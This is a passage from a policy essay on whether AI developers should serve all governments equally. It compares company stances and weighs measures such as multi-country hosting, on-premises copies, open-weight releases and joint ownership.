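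In May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States could lead a global AI governance body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought it could grow out of links between the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the AI safety institutes other countries are creating. White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject global governance of AI.

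In July, Sam Altman went further and proposed a forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This is closer to equal treatment than Anthropic's ban, because access would depend on a customer's conduct rather than on where its owner is based. However, the United States, OpenAI's home state, would lead the forum.

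Google moved away from an even-handed policy. After the staff protests of 2018, it promised not to pursue four kinds of AI work, which EFF, an American digital-rights group, lists as weapons, surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything contrary to accepted principles of international law and human rights. The promise not to build weapons applied to every government. Google removed all four promises in February 2025, and two senior executives wrote in the accompanying blog post that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). The new wording favours one group of governments and no longer rules out weapons.

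### Mistral and Zhipu

Mistral, the leading French developer, wants Europe to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, and describes AI as a tool that can secure Europe's autonomy and strengthen its strategic industries. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers that Europe has to capture the most profitable part of the AI business first and rebuild its cloud industry from there, according to French Tech Journal. Mistral also has a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry. Like the American companies, it has sided with its home region, though Europe has fewer chips than the United States.

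The Chinese developer Zhipu uses the most neutral language of these developers. It released GLM-5.2 as open weights just after Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and a co-founder, Tang Jie, called the sudden withdrawal of the American models "deeply regrettable", according to RTHK (2026). The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) quotes his view that "science should be global" and that nobody should be able to revoke access to frontier AI. Forkast notes that the model's download page promises "technical access without borders".

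The American order had just given Zhipu a strong selling point, but Zhipu is not independent of its own government. RTHK reports that Chinese public bodies use its models widely. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Tang repeated his case for openness in a memo to staff while Beijing was considering curbs on the best open models.

Some Chinese researchers seem to believe in openness for its own sake. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He broke off one thought about a future communist society because he worried that it would not get past the censors. Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

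None of these companies has a policy of offering every government the same service. A future developer might want one, or customers might insist on some protection against the developer's home state. Most available measures protect the customer better than they protect the company.

### Hosting in several countries

A developer can protect customers against war damage, cut connections and a single hostile host state by running its model in data centres in several countries. When drones hit the Amazon sites in the Gulf, customers in the UAE who had copies elsewhere could move their work.

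It does much less against the home state. The Fable 5 order applied to foreign users wherever the servers were, and the CLOUD Act also covers data that American companies store abroad.

If a model's weights are in a data centre in Jakarta, the Indonesian government could requisition the machines and keep the model running after the US government ordered the developer to stop. Customers there would be less likely to lose access, but the developer would face contradictory orders from two governments, and the US government could respond by refusing to let the next model's weights leave the country. A developer that expected this might never send its best weights abroad.

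### Copies that customers run themselves

Mistral lets customers choose where to run each part of their work. Its co-founder Timothée Lacroix described running private work on a company's own premises and heavier computing inside the customer's own country "for strategic autonomy" (Fortune, 2026).

A copy of the model on the customer's premises protects strongly against interception, because the developer never receives the questions. Neither the developer nor its government can switch the model off remotely or quietly alter its answers. The developer benefits too, because a court can't usefully order it to hand over conversations it doesn't have.

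The Pentagon has Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic can neither monitor nor switch off. A developer that wanted to treat governments alike could offer all of them the terms it gives its own country's military.

The home state could still forbid the sale, and China's draft export rules would require a licence for this arrangement. The customer also depends on the developer for new versions and can't easily find a flaw hidden in the model during training. The developer risks theft of each copy and loses most of its ability to notice misuse.

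### Releasing the weights

Releasing model weights openly comes closest to treating states equally in practice. Every government can download the same file, and the developer cannot later take it back from one of them.

Customers who use open-weight models get a model somewhat behind the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

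Several earlier flagship releases trailed by similar amounts. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The lag may be longer when measured against developers' unreleased models, which are often stronger. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

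A tax office would hardly notice a three-month delay, but a team defending government networks might, because it could face attackers who have the newer closed models.

A small country can run a good open model long before it can train one. GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a ministry needs at least ten chips to hold the model, plus some for working memory and more if many people use it at once. Training a competing model takes thousands of chips.

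Open models also make private copies of closed ones less valuable. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. If a ministry had somehow bought a copy of Fable 5 in June and received no updates, its model would by November have been weaker than one anyone could download for free.

Releasing a model's weights protects customers only for the model they already have. A government can still stop the next release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. Beijing could delay a release by slowing the automatic licences in its draft rules. Customers can guard against this by being ready to switch between American, Chinese and European models, since one government is unlikely to stop releases from all three.

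Outsiders also usually cannot check how a developer trained an open model. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the recipe for its training data. An open release treats everyone equally because the developer can no longer refuse anyone, but that means it can't stop an army from using the model or a criminal from removing its safeguards.

### A base in a small state

A developer might move to a country with fewer enemies and less interest in controlling other people's AI, and Switzerland is a test case. In 2025 its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that Mozilla singles out because the developers published its weights, training data and code. Outsiders can therefore look for the kind of manipulation that Crypto AG's customers missed.

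Apertus's largest version has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GLM-5.2. Its developers trained it on the Swiss national supercomputer, Alps, which runs on Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let eighteen close allies buy advanced American chips almost freely and limited sales to most other countries. The list of allies included France but not Switzerland, so Swiss neutrality looked like a disadvantage until the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before most of it took effect.

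Chips that a country already owns keep working, so a cut-off hurts most when the country needs the next generation. Mistral has the same problem, since Fortune reported that the company expected to have 50 megawatts of its own computing power that summer but that chips were still missing. Mistral is also unlikely to seem neutral to Russia, because France has a large army and belongs to NATO. Even so, European interest in local suppliers has grown since the June order. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) cites that order as proof that access to AI models is a matter of national security.

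A small home state has less reason to cut customers off, but it is also less able to protect the company. Denmark could not defend the Great Northern in 1940, and Switzerland could not easily make the United States sell it chips.

### Joint ownership

Several states could own a developer together, so that no single one could direct it. No frontier developer works this way. The Apertus group is a consortium, but all its members are Swiss. Lehane and Altman have proposed bodies that would set standards, not own models.

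Satellite communications offer a precedent. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries set up Intelsat, which owned a network of satellites in common. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61% of the shares and managed the system. Its share fell as other countries used the satellites more. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

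An AI consortium with a similar membership would prevent its largest member from cutting off the smaller ones if each member could inspect the training and keep its own full copy of the weights. Without the copies, whichever state housed the computers could still shut down the service. Shared ownership alone is weak protection, since thousands of banks own SWIFT and it still disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure.

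The consortium would be weakest during a war between two of its members, when it mattered most, because they would have to agree on whether it should serve either of them. A consortium of friendly states would avoid this problem, but it would be a bloc rather than a neutral supplier. Members that distrusted each other would also move slowly, in an industry where a three-month-old model is already considered behind.

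### Published rules for every government

The simplest measure is for a company to publish what it will and won't do for governments, and apply the same rules to all of them. A foreign ministry could then check whether it gets the same terms as the Pentagon. The company could also refuse a private request from officials by pointing to its rules, which is easier than inventing a reason.

OpenAI published its national security principles in July 2026. Their ban on "mass domestic surveillance" can be read in two ways. If it protects only Americans, it is no more neutral than Anthropic's limits. If it bars each government from mass surveillance of its own people, it applies the same rule to every government but still allows mass surveillance of foreigners. An even-handed developer that cared about surveillance would ban mass surveillance of anyone.

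A company can make its promise easier to check by publishing how many requests it receives from each government and how many it grants. It can also put the terms in customers' contracts, so that breaking them costs money. But no promise overrides a law, and a government can forbid the company to mention some orders. The company can also change its mind, as Google did seven years after making its pledge.

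### Should a developer be neutral?

People who want companies to stand apart from governments often argue that AI gives a state too much power to be left unchecked. Amodei partly agrees, writing that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI and that each needs checks. In January he said that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder. The dangers he named included mass surveillance, swarms of autonomous weapons and personalised propaganda.

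This supports independence more than neutrality. A company can turn down its own country's army and also refuse to serve China's, as Anthropic has done. But treating states equally makes a refusal easier to defend, because a company that makes no exceptions can say it is not judging the government that asked.

The usual objection is that nobody elected the company. OpenAI says that the democratic process should answer the most consequential questions about AI in national security, and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". That is a good reason for an American company to obey American law at home, but a weaker reason for Washington to decide what Indonesians may use, because Indonesians have no vote in American elections or on Anthropic's board. If consent is what matters, the people affected abroad also need a say, and neither the company nor its government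 gives them one.

The Toda Peace Institute makes a similar point against Amodei's coalition. It argues that democracies earn the authority to make rules by letting others help write them, so a coalition built to exclude countries weakens its own authority. It also argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, governance must extend beyond the coalition, and it wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification. Amodei could reply that his coalition is open to newcomers and that the United Nations is even slower than Congress, whose slowness prompted his essay. But countries that joined later would still be signing rules written by the founders.

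The hardest objection to neutrality is that it helps hostile states. A developer could refuse to build hacking tools for anyone and still help a hostile army, because the same model that writes software for a bank can write it for a missile factory. A civilian customer could also pass its access on, willingly or under its government's orders. For this reason, Anthropic looks at who owns a company as well as where it is.

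The ban's effect depends on what else Chinese companies can use. They can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so for most work the ban keeps them a few months behind and denies them the convenience of a hosted service. That seems a small gain for shutting out customers such as Shanghai-owned design studios in Singapore. The gain is larger in hacking, where the lead is six or seven months. If progress is as fast as Amodei expects, even three months could matter a lot, and he would be right to worry about giving them away. The figures support restricting the most dangerous abilities, for every government that cannot be trusted with them, more than restricting customers by nationality.

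Deciding which states to trust also makes it hard to stay neutral. Microsoft helped Ukraine and suspended sales in Russia, and few people outside Russia think it should have treated the two alike. A developer could handle such cases with a general rule, such as refusing to serve any army that has invaded another country. The rule would be worded the same for every state, but someone would have to decide which wars count as invasions. A company that defers to its home state on this is no longer neutral, while one that decides for itself is making foreign policy that nobody voted for.

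A developer could instead use an outside judgment, such as a vote of the United Nations General Assembly. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Such votes are rare and political, and many wars never produce one, but a company could not arrange the result. An American developer using this rule would have to apply it to the American army as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not offered to do that.
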